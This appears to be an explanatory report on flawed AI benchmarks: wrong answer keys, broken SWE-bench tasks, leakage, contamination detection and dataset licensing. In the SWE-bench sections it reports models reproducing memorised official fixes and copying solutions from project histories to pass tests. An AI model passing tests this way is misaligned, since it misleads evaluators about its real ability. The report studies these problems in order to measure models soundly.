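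More careful annotators would remove errors, but they might still disagree about a mixed review. Collecting many opinions per item helps to separate errors from such disagreements. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) counts an official answer in VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures, as disputed if fewer than half of the question's ten annotators gave it. For CIFAR-10, where about 50 people had voted on each image, Guo counts a label as wrong only if another class received the most votes. This was true of 0.8% of the images.

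Even careful reviewers differ over which labels are errors. The experts who reviewed ImageNet for the 2021 study at first agreed on 77% of the images and settled the rest by discussion. Two other teams, one in 2020 and one in 2026, each relabelled ImageNet's whole validation set, which researchers commonly use as its test set. The 2020 team judged 15.7% of the original labels wrong. The 2026 team, whose work *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes, judged 11.1% wrong. Guo finds that the two teams agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images.

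### Why checking only disputed items gives a biased rate

If an auditor checks only the items on which models' answers differ from the key, the share of wrong keys among those items will overstate the error rate for the whole test, because models' answers differ from wrong keys more often than from right ones. Dividing the number of errors found by the size of the whole test understates the rate, because it counts every unchecked key as right. The auditor can miss a wrong key if the models have memorised it, make the same mistake as the annotator or produce the same answer by chance.

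Guo's figures for ImageNet show how large both biases can be. All 66 classifiers in the main comparison got the same 1,892 of the 50,000 images wrong, and 61% of these images had a wrong label. An auditor who checked only these images would report an error rate of 61% of the images checked, or about 2% of the whole set. The rate for the full set was 11.1%, so this audit would miss about four-fifths of the wrong labels.

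The 2021 audit has the second kind of bias because it didn't check labels that hadn't been flagged as suspect. To find out what it had missed, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review one flagged and one unflagged image from each ImageNet class that had both. The experts found problems with the labels of 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. Because 89% of all images were unflagged, the estimated share of problem labels in the whole set rose from about 6% to about 20%. In more than half of the problem cases in the unflagged group, the recorded label and the suggested one were both right. If such cases count as correct in both groups, the estimate falls to about 9%, close to the 11.1% from the newest relabelling.

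The newest audit of MMLU also relies on disputed items. In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 questions. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that on 69 questions, all twelve models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remained unresolved. The models' answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other. One of the wrong keys was for a question about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system would affect US net exports and GDP. The keyed answer was that both would fall, but the purchase leaves GDP unchanged, as all twelve models answered.

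The 63 errors are 91% of the disputed questions and 1.2% of all the questions, but neither figure is MMLU's error rate. MMLU-Redux, the earlier review by Gema and colleagues, had corrected 85 keys in the same set of questions, and the unanimity test caught only 34 of those. Adding the 29 errors that Yue and Vance found beyond MMLU-Redux makes 114 known wrong keys, or 2.1% of the questions. If the test caught the same 40% of unknown errors as of known ones, there would be about 158 wrong keys in total, or 2.9%. This estimate is rough and probably low, since the errors that human reviewers find may also be the ones that models detect.

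Agreement among models is also weaker evidence of a faulty key than it seems. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models that handle images and text on MMStar, a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% if their answers were matched at random. Some of this agreement comes from faulty keys, but models with similar training also make similar mistakes, so a person still has to check each disputed item.

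A sounder design also checks a random sample of the undisputed items, as *From Small to Large* (2026) does for medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, judged 445 questions on which four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve tested models missed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve got right. It was not told which group a question came from. A second reviewer was instructed to defend the published key, and an objection stood only if that reviewer also rejected the key. Among 94 questions where at least eight models agreed on another answer, the objection stood in 59. However, the judgments come from AI models, and the researchers published them for clinicians to check. The random sample of 60 is also small. Even if it contained no errors, the true error rate among questions that all twelve models got right could be as high as 5%.

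Developers sometimes make harder tests by keeping only the items that current models fail, which builds the same bias into the test. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that an earlier model misclassified in all 324 crops. According to the newest relabelling, 32% of the images it took from ImageNet have no correct accepted answer.

### When wrong keys change the ranking

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 50 of them with wrong keys. Model A answers every item correctly but scores 950, because the wrong keys mark 50 of its answers as errors. Model B answers 940 of the 950 sound items correctly and has memorised 20 of the wrong keys, so it scores 960 and ranks first. If an auditor removes the 50 faulty items, A scores 100% and B scores 98.9% (940 out of 950).

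A larger test with the same share of wrong keys would not reduce the error they cause, because that error doesn't average out the way sampling error does. A model can score above 950 only by matching some of the wrong keys, so a very high score on this test would be suspicious.

In practice, rankings are often more stable than this. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models before and after removing errors and found the order largely unchanged. Removing 125 questions from the medical test raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the order only between two models that had been tied.

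The models' ranking changed greatly when Northcutt and colleagues looked only at images with a clear corrected label. A large model called NASNet matched the wrong labels more often than any other model but ranked 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models learn the annotators' habitual mistakes. Their method may also have favoured models in the ResNet family, because it used the predictions of ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, to find suspected errors and propose corrections.

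They also estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 in the overall ranking on corrected labels if correctable errors made up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%. A company whose own test set is noisy could therefore choose the worse of two models.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects and consists of a reported problem and the code as it stood before the repair. The model writes a change to the code without seeing the tests that will score it. The change must pass all of these tests. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, and others check that everything else still works.

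Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were vague or had tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers per task, and in August 2024 released 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Developers came to report scores on it routinely when announcing new models. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

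In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six engineers had examined each of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details the task never mentioned. One task's tests load a function called `get_annotation`, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other faults that the original programmers repaired at the same time.

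The 138 tasks were ones a model had trouble with, so 59.4% is another rate from disputed items. It amounts to 82 tasks, which means at least 16% of the full 500 are faulty. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not much above the record of 80.9%. The apparent slowdown in AI may have been largely due to this limit.

OpenAI's second reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not call for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter was added to the software around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task over 15 turns. The responses showed that all three had been exposed to some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced an official repair from a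 short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task and its repair when given only the task's number. The two faults reinforce each other, because a model that has memorized the official repair can meet requirements that nobody could infer from the task.

### The same problem in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the benchmark's public set of 731 tasks in four programming languages. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

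In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of 286 suspect tasks, which an automated filter had picked out by examining the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. In one review, AI agents investigated each suspect by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the whole set. In the other, five engineers reviewed each suspect, which led to a count of 249, or 34.1%. Besides tests that were too strict and instructions that left out requirements, reviewers found misleading instructions and tests so thin that incomplete repairs could pass. The engineers named thin tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the agents' figure.

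The estimate could be too high or too low. The deeper reviews covered only the 286 suspect tasks, so any faults in the other 445 were not counted. The reviewers also had no sound tasks mixed in with the suspect ones, so it is hard to tell how often they would have called a sound task broken.

Broken tasks can also raise scores. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the whole set. Tests that check too little, lucky guesses and memorised solutions could all explain this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. On SWE-bench Verified, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would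 have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. The AI systems had no chance to respond to comments, as a human programmer would, so this does not show that they were unable to write acceptable code.

The finding that many failures are the test's fault is convenient for OpenAI, whose scores have stalled and whose customers compare models on these tests. But OpenAI also disclosed memorisation by its own model and had to retract its own advice. A more practical worry is that outsiders can't check the work in detail, because, as Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI didn't publish which tasks it judged broken. They can inspect the specific examples, and the research organisation Epoch AI also marks the older test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

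### Repairing a test

An auditor can delete a faulty item, correct its key or accept several answers, but each of these changes makes new scores incomparable with old ones. In the example, Model A's score rises from 95% to 100% although the model has not changed. Anyone who compared its new score with a rival's old one would wrongly attribute the increase to an improvement in the model.

FrontierMath is a test of very hard mathematics that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to part of it. At its release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that, after a human review, a new version in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing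 12. The old version remains available as v1, so readers can tell which version a score belongs to.

Keeping both versions of a test set lets readers tell which one each score came from, but comparing models across versions requires rescoring the older models. This takes little work if someone has kept their answers and the questions have not changed. Otherwise the models have to be run on the test again, which is impossible once a developer has withdrawn them. The newest ImageNet relabelling makes rescoring easier by keeping its labels compatible with the old ones wherever it can. Guo rescored models on the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard with corrected answers. The best model's accuracy changed by 1.0 point, with a margin of error that includes zero, and models in the top ten moved by up to two places.

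Corrections can also favour the models whose answers the auditor happened to read. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, first read the rejected answers of a few models and found some that fitted all the clues. Accepting only those would have been unfair to the other models, whose rejected answers nobody had read. There were 18,866 different rejected answers, too many to read, so the paper also checked every one that had occurred at least six times, added the valid ones to the key and rescored every model.

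## How do leakage and contamination inflate published results?

Leakage occurs when researchers build or choose a model using information they would not have about new cases. It can make a score too high even if every answer in the key is correct. Some forms of leakage barely change the results, but others account for a new method's entire apparent advantage. Contamination is the form in which test items, or their answers, appear in a model's training data. It is the main worry with language models, and every current detection method has serious gaps.

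### How information gets across the split

Researchers usually process their data before training, for example by putting columns on a common scale or filling in missing values. If they do this before splitting the data into training and test sets, the test rows influence the training rows. Several studies of civil war, described below, made this mistake.

Another mistake is to try several models on the test set and keep the best. ImageNet researchers did this for years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) points out that most papers used the same images to develop and test their models.

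Copies of one example can also end up in both the training and test sets. A common cause is oversampling, in which researchers duplicate examples of a rare class, such as patients with an unusual disease, so that the model trains on more of them. If they do this before splitting the data, the model trains on copies of its test cases.

Random splits can inflate results when the order of the data matters. Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector on a random sample of last year's card payments and tests it on the rest. Some of the test payments are from March, but the training data includes tricks that fraudsters invented in December, which no detector could have been trained on in March.

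Test data can also leak into training when a dataset contains many samples from each person. Liu and Szirányi built a system that lets rescue drones recognise ten gestures, and reported an accuracy above 99%. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, objects that all their data came from six people and that they chose a random 10% of it as the test set. The same people therefore appear in both the training and test sets, while a real drone has to recognise gestures from strangers. Varga did not test the system on new people, so it is unknown how much the split inflated the accuracy.

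A column in the data can reveal the outcome a model is supposed to predict. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) mentions a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it.

### Hundreds of affected papers

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers in which researchers had documented such errors in their own fields. Together these covered 294 affected papers in 17 fields. They have continued the list online. The table in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, dated May 2024, lists 648 affected papers in 30 fields, based on 41 reviews.

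These totals are not error rates, because some of the reviews covered a field systematically and others criticised a single paper. Among the systematic reviews, the share of papers with faults ranges from 18 of 122 in a review of neuroimaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. The definition is also broad enough to include studies with no test set and studies whose test set is unrepresentative, such as one on autism that left out the borderline cases.

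Still, the true number is probably much higher. Most reviewers read only the papers, not the code, where many errors occur, and most fields have had no review. The newsletter article *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls the figure of about 650 "a vast underestimate". Leakage also occurs in prominent papers. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited over 600 times before anyone found the leakage.

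A random sample would give a better idea of how common such problems are. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 101 papers and found only one without any fault. They counted faults of design and reporting in general, so their result does not show how common leakage is.

### The case of civil war prediction

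Political scientists try to predict civil wars from data such as GDP, poverty rates and whether a country is a democracy. They long relied on logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Several papers then reported that more complex models, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), did far better. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on predicting civil war that used a separate test set and shared all their code and data. They checked the code and found leakage in four papers, the only four that claimed that complex models did better.

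Papers in this field often measure performance by AUC, the "area under the curve". AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which war broke out than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

In the paper by Muchlinski and colleagues, the leak came from imputing the training and test data together. Imputation fills in missing values with estimates based on the rest of the data, and it can draw on every column, including the one that records whether war broke out. An estimated GDP figure may then contain information about the outcome, and a flexible model can learn to use that information. Two other papers, one of them by Wang, incorrectly reused an imputed dataset. The fourth included close stand-ins for the outcome as columns.

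Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and reran the analyses. In Wang's paper, the complex model's lead over logistic regression shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. In the other three papers, the complex models did no better than the simple ones. Leakage had raised the simple models' scores too, but the complex models had gained more from it. Leakage can therefore reverse a paper's conclusion, whereas wrong labels usually leave the ranking of models nearly unchanged.

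The results were still imprecise after the leakage was corrected. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One test set contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and the AUC of 0.85 reported on it had a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

### Why the best of ten models scores too high

Choosing a model by its test score inflates that score, even if the code has no mistakes. Suppose the team with the bird photographs trains ten models that would each be right on 80% of all future photographs. On 1,000 test photographs, each model's score has a standard error of about 1.26 percentage points. The team reports the highest of the ten scores.

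If the models' errors are independent, the scores behave roughly like ten draws from a normal distribution. The highest of ten such draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

1.54 × 1.26 ≈ 1.9 points.

The team should therefore expect to report about 82% for a model that gets 80% of new photographs right. With 100 models, the factor rises to 2.51 and the excess to 3.2 points. With ten models and 10,000 photographs, the excess is only 0.6 points.

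In practice, models tend to get the same photographs wrong, which reduces the excess. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, half of the variance is luck that all ten share, which gives none of them an advantage over the others. The excess is then multiplied by √0.5, which brings it down to about 1.4 points. Choosing the model on the validation set instead avoids the excess altogether.

### How much each kind of leakage matters

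Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured these effects on 2,047 tabular datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Half had fewer than about 1,900 rows. Roth ran each analysis twice on the same data with the same splits, once correctly and once with a deliberate mistake, and compared the AUCs. This paired design cancels out differences in difficulty between datasets. The table shows the average changes.

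| Mistake | Change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling columns with the test rows included | 0.000 |
| Deciding when to stop training by the test score | +0.008 |
| Copying 10% of test rows into the training set | +0.013 to +0.026 |
| Replacing categories with their average outcome, test rows included | +0.021 |
| Splitting time-ordered data at random (14 datasets) | +0.023 |
| Choosing the best of ten model configurations by test score | +0.040 |
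| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 |

None of the nine preprocessing mistakes that Roth reports raised AUC by more than 0.005, although textbooks warn about preprocessing more than anything else. Such small effects make sense, because the average of a column hardly changes when a fifth of the rows are left out. They don't rule out inflated scores in the civil war papers, because none of these experiments involved imputation. Preprocessing also matters more when it uses the outcome, as the fourth row of the table shows. Using the test rows to help choose which columns to keep added only 0.001 in ordinary datasets, but 0.018 in datasets with more than one column for every ten rows, which are common in genetics.

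The effect of duplicates depends on the model. Decision trees, which can memorise individual rows, gained the most from them, and naive Bayes, a very simple method, gained the least.

Part of the 0.040 for choosing by test score is a real improvement. The correct version picked one configuration at random, and the best of ten is often truly better than a random one. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the effect in a dataset of typical size but only 10% in one with 10,000 rows. This estimate treats the gain from picking the best seed as pure luck. (A seed is a number that fixes the random choices made in training.)

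The results for seeds are the least convincing in the paper. Picking the best of ten seeds added 0.045 in one experiment. In another, it added 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which produces the same model whatever the seed. In a third, the gain fell from 0.059 with 2,000 rows to 0.007 with 5,000. If the effect of luck shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, as Roth assumes, the gain should have fallen only to about 0.037. The 2,000-row and 5,000-row results come from different groups of datasets, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

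The study's only author also develops software meant to prevent such mistakes and has not yet released the raw results. The study covers only tables, not images or text, and the mistakes it tests are artificial. The broad contrast between harmless scaling and harmful selection is still believable because it appeared in both halves of the collection and agrees with the theory. The exact figures should not be applied to neural networks.

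### What the rebuilt ImageNet test set showed

Recht and colleagues did not conclude that repeated reuse of the ImageNet test set had inflated scores, although Roth cites their study as "evidence that years of repeated test-set reuse had inflated the original measurements". One might expect large inflation, because choosing the best of ten models can inflate a score and thousands of papers have tested models on the same ImageNet images.

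Researchers built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions. When they ran existing models on the new set, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model on the old set dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

The order of the models hardly changed. The top model on the old test set slipped to third place and the fourth-place model rose to first, but AlexNet, the 2012 winner, stayed in 64th place. If reuse of the old test set had caused the drop in accuracy, newer models should have lost the most, because they had benefited from more years of tuning on it. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, too, the scores of the newest models fell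 least.

A rough calculation also suggests that selecting the highest-scoring models cannot explain such a drop. The old set has 50,000 images, so the standard error at 80% accuracy is 0.18 points. The best of 1,000 equally good, independent models would score about 0.6 points too high. Repeated tuning with feedback from the test set could inflate scores by more than that, but 11 points would be a lot.

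Recht and colleagues think their photographs were slightly harder than the originals. They had measured the share of crowd workers who agreed that each photograph showed its intended class, and they built three test sets from the same pool. In the main set, which they matched to ImageNet, agreement averaged 73% and accuracy fell by 11.8 points. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points in a set with 85% agreement and rose by 2.1 points in one with 93%. A small change in how people select photographs can thus move scores by about 14 points. They do not rule out that reuse of the original test set inflated all models' scores by about the same amount, which would leave the models' ranking intact.

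Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later explained why the new photographs were harder despite the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so its rating depended partly on chance. ImageNet's makers had already removed unclear photographs, but the new pool from Flickr still contained many. A Flickr photograph rated 75% was therefore more likely than an ImageNet photograph with the same rating to be an unclear one rated too high by chance. When 40 workers judged each photograph, the average rating was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After correction for this bias, 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5 points either way. Test-set reuse may account for some of that remainder, but not for most of the drop.

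### How test questions reach language models

ImageNet models train on a fixed set of photographs, but language models train on much of the web, where test questions are widely available. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, lists three ways test questions get into training data: web pages quote them, developers generate synthetic text from benchmark problems, and public training datasets sometimes include test sets by mistake.

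*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact copies of test items, paraphrases of them, and different items from the same source. Training on the third kind was normal and honest in older machine learning, when researchers trained models on ImageNet's training photographs and tested them on its test photographs. It becomes a problem when people read a score as a sign of general ability, because a model trained on thousands of puzzles of one type may do well on that type and no better on anything else.

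### Searching the training data

The usual way to look for contamination is to search the training data for strings of words that also occur in test items. The developers of K2-Horizon checked their data against 208 benchmarks for matching strings of eight words or word parts. They removed the matching documents for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. In the source with the highest share of matches, 0.026% of documents matched. Even this small share can matter, because tests are tiny compared with training sets. In a source with a million documents, 0.026% is 260 documents, enough to hold every question of a small test.

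Outsiders can run such a search only if the developer publishes the training data, which few do. The Allen Institute for AI published the data for Olmo 3. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched about 260 gigabytes of its text. They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in the data word for word, even though the developers had run their own check. The developers have since fixed this.

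Spiesberger and colleagues looked mainly for reworded items, which a search for matching strings misses. One AI model turned each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and another judged the closest pairs. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, which come from programming contests. The best standard filter would have removed 6.5% of the CodeForces matches and fewer than 0.3% of those for MBPP.

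Their definition of an equivalent is broad, however, and includes any training example that poses the same task or a more general one. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which programmers do all the time, so a large collection of code is bound to contain it even if nobody leaked the test.

To see whether reworded items matter, the researchers trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Olmo 3's accuracy rose from 66% to about 86–88%, with equal gains on the half it had not practised. Scores on a similar test did not improve, but this is only weak evidence that the skill was narrow, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test.

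In a more realistic trial, the researchers mixed four reworded versions of each practised question into 10,000 ordinary training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unpractised questions than the same models trained without the reworded items. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse. The amount of contamination is also debatable. It matches the rate the researchers estimated for a single MBPP problem, but they applied it to 125 questions at once, so reworded items made up 5% of the training examples. They found no equivalents of MuSR questions in the parts of Olmo 3's data they searched. The trial therefore shows that such contamination could raise scores, but it doesn't measure how much any published score has been inflated.

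### Testing the model instead of the data

If the training data is secret, an outsider can look for signs of memorisation in the model. A language model assigns a probability to each token, and it tends to assign unusually high probabilities to text it was trained on. Perplexity measures how predictable a whole text is to the model. A variant called Min-K% looks only at the least likely tokens, on the theory that a memorised text contains few very unlikely ones. Text can also be predictable because it is conventional, so predictability doesn't prove memorisation. Testers can also ask the model to complete a test item, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. Reciting the item is strong evidence of contamination, but failing to recite it proves little.

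Existing tests for contamination work poorly when a model was trained on the benchmark questions during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards correct answers. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier stages train a model to reproduce given text, which makes that text more probable. Reinforcement learning rewards any reasoning that reaches the right answer, so the question and its official solution need not become more probable. The researchers used half the problems from two mathematics competitions for reinforcement learning, and existing methods did little better than guessing at identifying which half the model had been trained on.

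The researchers' own method has the model solve a problem, then solve it again in a different way. If the model was trained on the problem, it tends to repeat its first approach, and its uncertainty rises and falls at nearly the same points. The method improved detection of contamination by up to 30%. It requires the model's token probabilities, which many companies do not release, and the researchers tested it on fairly small models that they had contaminated themselves.

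A third option is to write new items and see whether scores drop. The rebuilt ImageNet test set shows that a drop alone is weak evidence of contamination, because the new items may just be harder. It is more suspicious if one model drops much further than others of similar ability. Contamination can also go undetected because scores don't drop. In the MuSR experiments, training on reworded items raised scores on unseen questions just as much, so new questions of the same type would not have exposed it.

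### Private and renewed tests

Organisers can keep the test items secret and score the models themselves, as many competitions do. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend this for science as well, where the same team usually holds both the training and test data. Secrecy prevents direct copying, but entrants can still tune their models to the scores they get back. An algorithm called the Ladder limits this by showing entrants a new score only if it clearly beats their previous best. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may have unintentionally followed a similar rule, since they mostly build on methods that beat the previous best result.

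Private tests also have drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check the answer key for errors. The organisers have to send the questions to a company if they want to test a model that runs only on its servers. A developer who knows the format can produce thousands of similar questions for training without seeing the real ones.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend tests that organisers keep adding to, or that draw items at random from a growing pool. Questions written after a model finished training cannot have been in its training data. But the difficulty may drift between editions, so models can be compared fairly only on the same edition. They also suggest reporting a second test of the same skill. If only the main score rises, the model has probably learned that particular test without improving at the skill.

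Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form for scientific papers. Authors use it to justify their data split, their use of each column and their choice of a test set to represent the cases they make claims about. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the form would have exposed the errors in all four civil war papers. But authors can fill it in wrongly, and reviewers can verify the answers only if they have the code and data.

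## Why is it hard to tell where a dataset came from and what may be done with it?

A dataset's provenance is the record of where its data came from and what people did to it. People need this record to check training data for leaked test questions, or to find out whether a company may use the data. It often goes missing because people build datasets out of other datasets, and copying the contents takes less work than copying the notes about them. The licence listed beside a dataset, which states what others may do with it, is a poor substitute. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2023) checked 1,858 datasets and found that popular sites listed no licence for about 70% of them, and that many of the licences they did list were wrong.

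### How a photograph loses its history

CommonPool contains 12.8 billion captioned images, taken from the web archive Common Crawl for the DataComp benchmark. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages an image passes through to enter CommonPool and then a model. For example, a photographer might put a wedding picture on a studio website, beside the studio's name and a note that forbids commercial use.

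1. Common Crawl archives the page. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated visitors what to leave alone, but this photographer hasn't written one. The couple may not know that the picture is online.
2. CommonPool's curators extract the image's web address and its alt text, a short description for people who cannot see the picture. The studio's name and the note on commercial use stay behind on the page.
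3. The curators publish a table of addresses and captions under CC BY 4.0, a licence that allows commercial use. The licence covers the table and not the images. The curators say that the data is meant for academic research, but the licence contains no such limit.
4. A user runs a script that downloads every image from its address. By now the photographer may have added a robots.txt file that bans AI crawlers. The script ignores it, though it does respect refusals attached to single images.
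5. The user trains a model and may never say which data went into it.

Each participant can say that another is responsible. LAION-5B is an older collection built in much the same way. When someone found their own medical records through it and wanted them removed, one of its makers replied that removal was up to the website, since the makers "are not hosting any of these images".

### Consent and personal data

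Many website owners have recently started to restrict crawling. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) found that in less than a year, robots.txt files had newly restricted about 5% of the tokens in C4 and other major web datasets. Nearly 45% of all tokens came from sites whose terms of service contain some restriction.

These refusals do not affect copies that already exist. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the websites behind CommonPool and found 353,000 robots.txt files that name Common Crawl's crawler. Because Common Crawl obeys such files, the researchers suspect that the owners added the rule after Common Crawl archived their pages.

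Robots.txt also gives website owners only limited control. It has no legal force, and they cannot use it to allow crawling only for search engines or non-commercial research. It records the wishes of whoever runs the website, who may be neither the photographer nor the person in the photograph. If many sites use it to restrict crawling, *Consent in Crisis* predicts that the remaining data will be older and contain less news and fewer forums.

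The people in the data have even less say. Hong and colleagues found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool and estimated that at least 136,000 of its images show résumés. To protect people, the curators ran a face detector, and the download script blurs the faces it found. The detector caught about 90% of faces in the curators' own tests, but the dataset has billions of images, and Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector missed real faces in at least 100 million of them. Users can also switch the blurring off, and the published positions of the faces make them easy to extract.

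Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets and models, offers a tool that lets people find their data in CommonPool and remove it. But people will look only if they suspect they are in the collection, and removing their data doesn't delete copies that others have already downloaded. By the time of the study, users had downloaded CommonPool and its subsets 2.2 million times.

### What a licence on a dataset can grant

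Copyright automatically gives the creator of a work the exclusive right to copy and adapt it. A licence is the creator's permission for others to do so, and nobody can give permission for something they don't own.

SQuAD, a reading test that Longpre and colleagues use as an example, shows which parts of a dataset its compilers can license. They took paragraphs from more than 500 Wikipedia articles and paid crowd workers to write over 100,000 questions about them. The compilers can license the questions. In the United States they may also hold rights in the selection and arrangement of the whole, and the European Union has separate rights for makers of databases. The paragraphs remain under Wikipedia's own terms, which include a share-alike condition that adapted copies must carry the same licence. Some compilers are open about such limits. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management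 Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) describes one team that licensed the videos it had from the company Kuaishou but said that it could not license those from YouTube.

Some people attach a licence to data they have no right to license. The dataset Books3 contained 196,640 books from a pirate library, and people shared it under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) call this "license laundering" in *Don't Trust the Label*. A Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023, after several companies had trained models on it.

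A developer without a valid licence may still have a defence. American law permits some copying without permission as "fair use", and the EU has an exception for data mining. The courts have not settled how far fair use protects AI training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, so the outcome depended on where the copies came from. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, another court rejected the defence for a product that arguably competed with the source of its data. Longpre and colleagues expect fair use to protect developers less when they copy a dataset made specifically for training, because the copy then serves the same purpose as the original.

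It is also unclear whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its data. If it doesn't, a share-alike condition may apply only to the dataset and not to the model. Researchers also disagree about what a missing licence means. Jewitt, Li and colleagues take it to mean that the creator keeps all rights. Longpre and colleagues argue that such a dataset comes with no conditions, so developers can often treat it as open to commercial use, depending on the country and how much risk they will accept. The second reading is riskier to rely on, since copyright applies even without a notice.

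### The 2023 audit of dataset licences

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine learning researchers, made the first large check of these labels. It chose 44 popular collections of data for fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a language model learns to follow instructions. For each of the 1,858 datasets in them, annotators gathered every licence they could find in papers, code repositories and hosting sites. They accepted a licence only if the dataset's creators had applied it to the data itself, not to the accompanying code, and used the strictest if there were several. They sorted the datasets into commercial, non-commercial, academic-only and unspecified, and compared the results with the listings on three websites.

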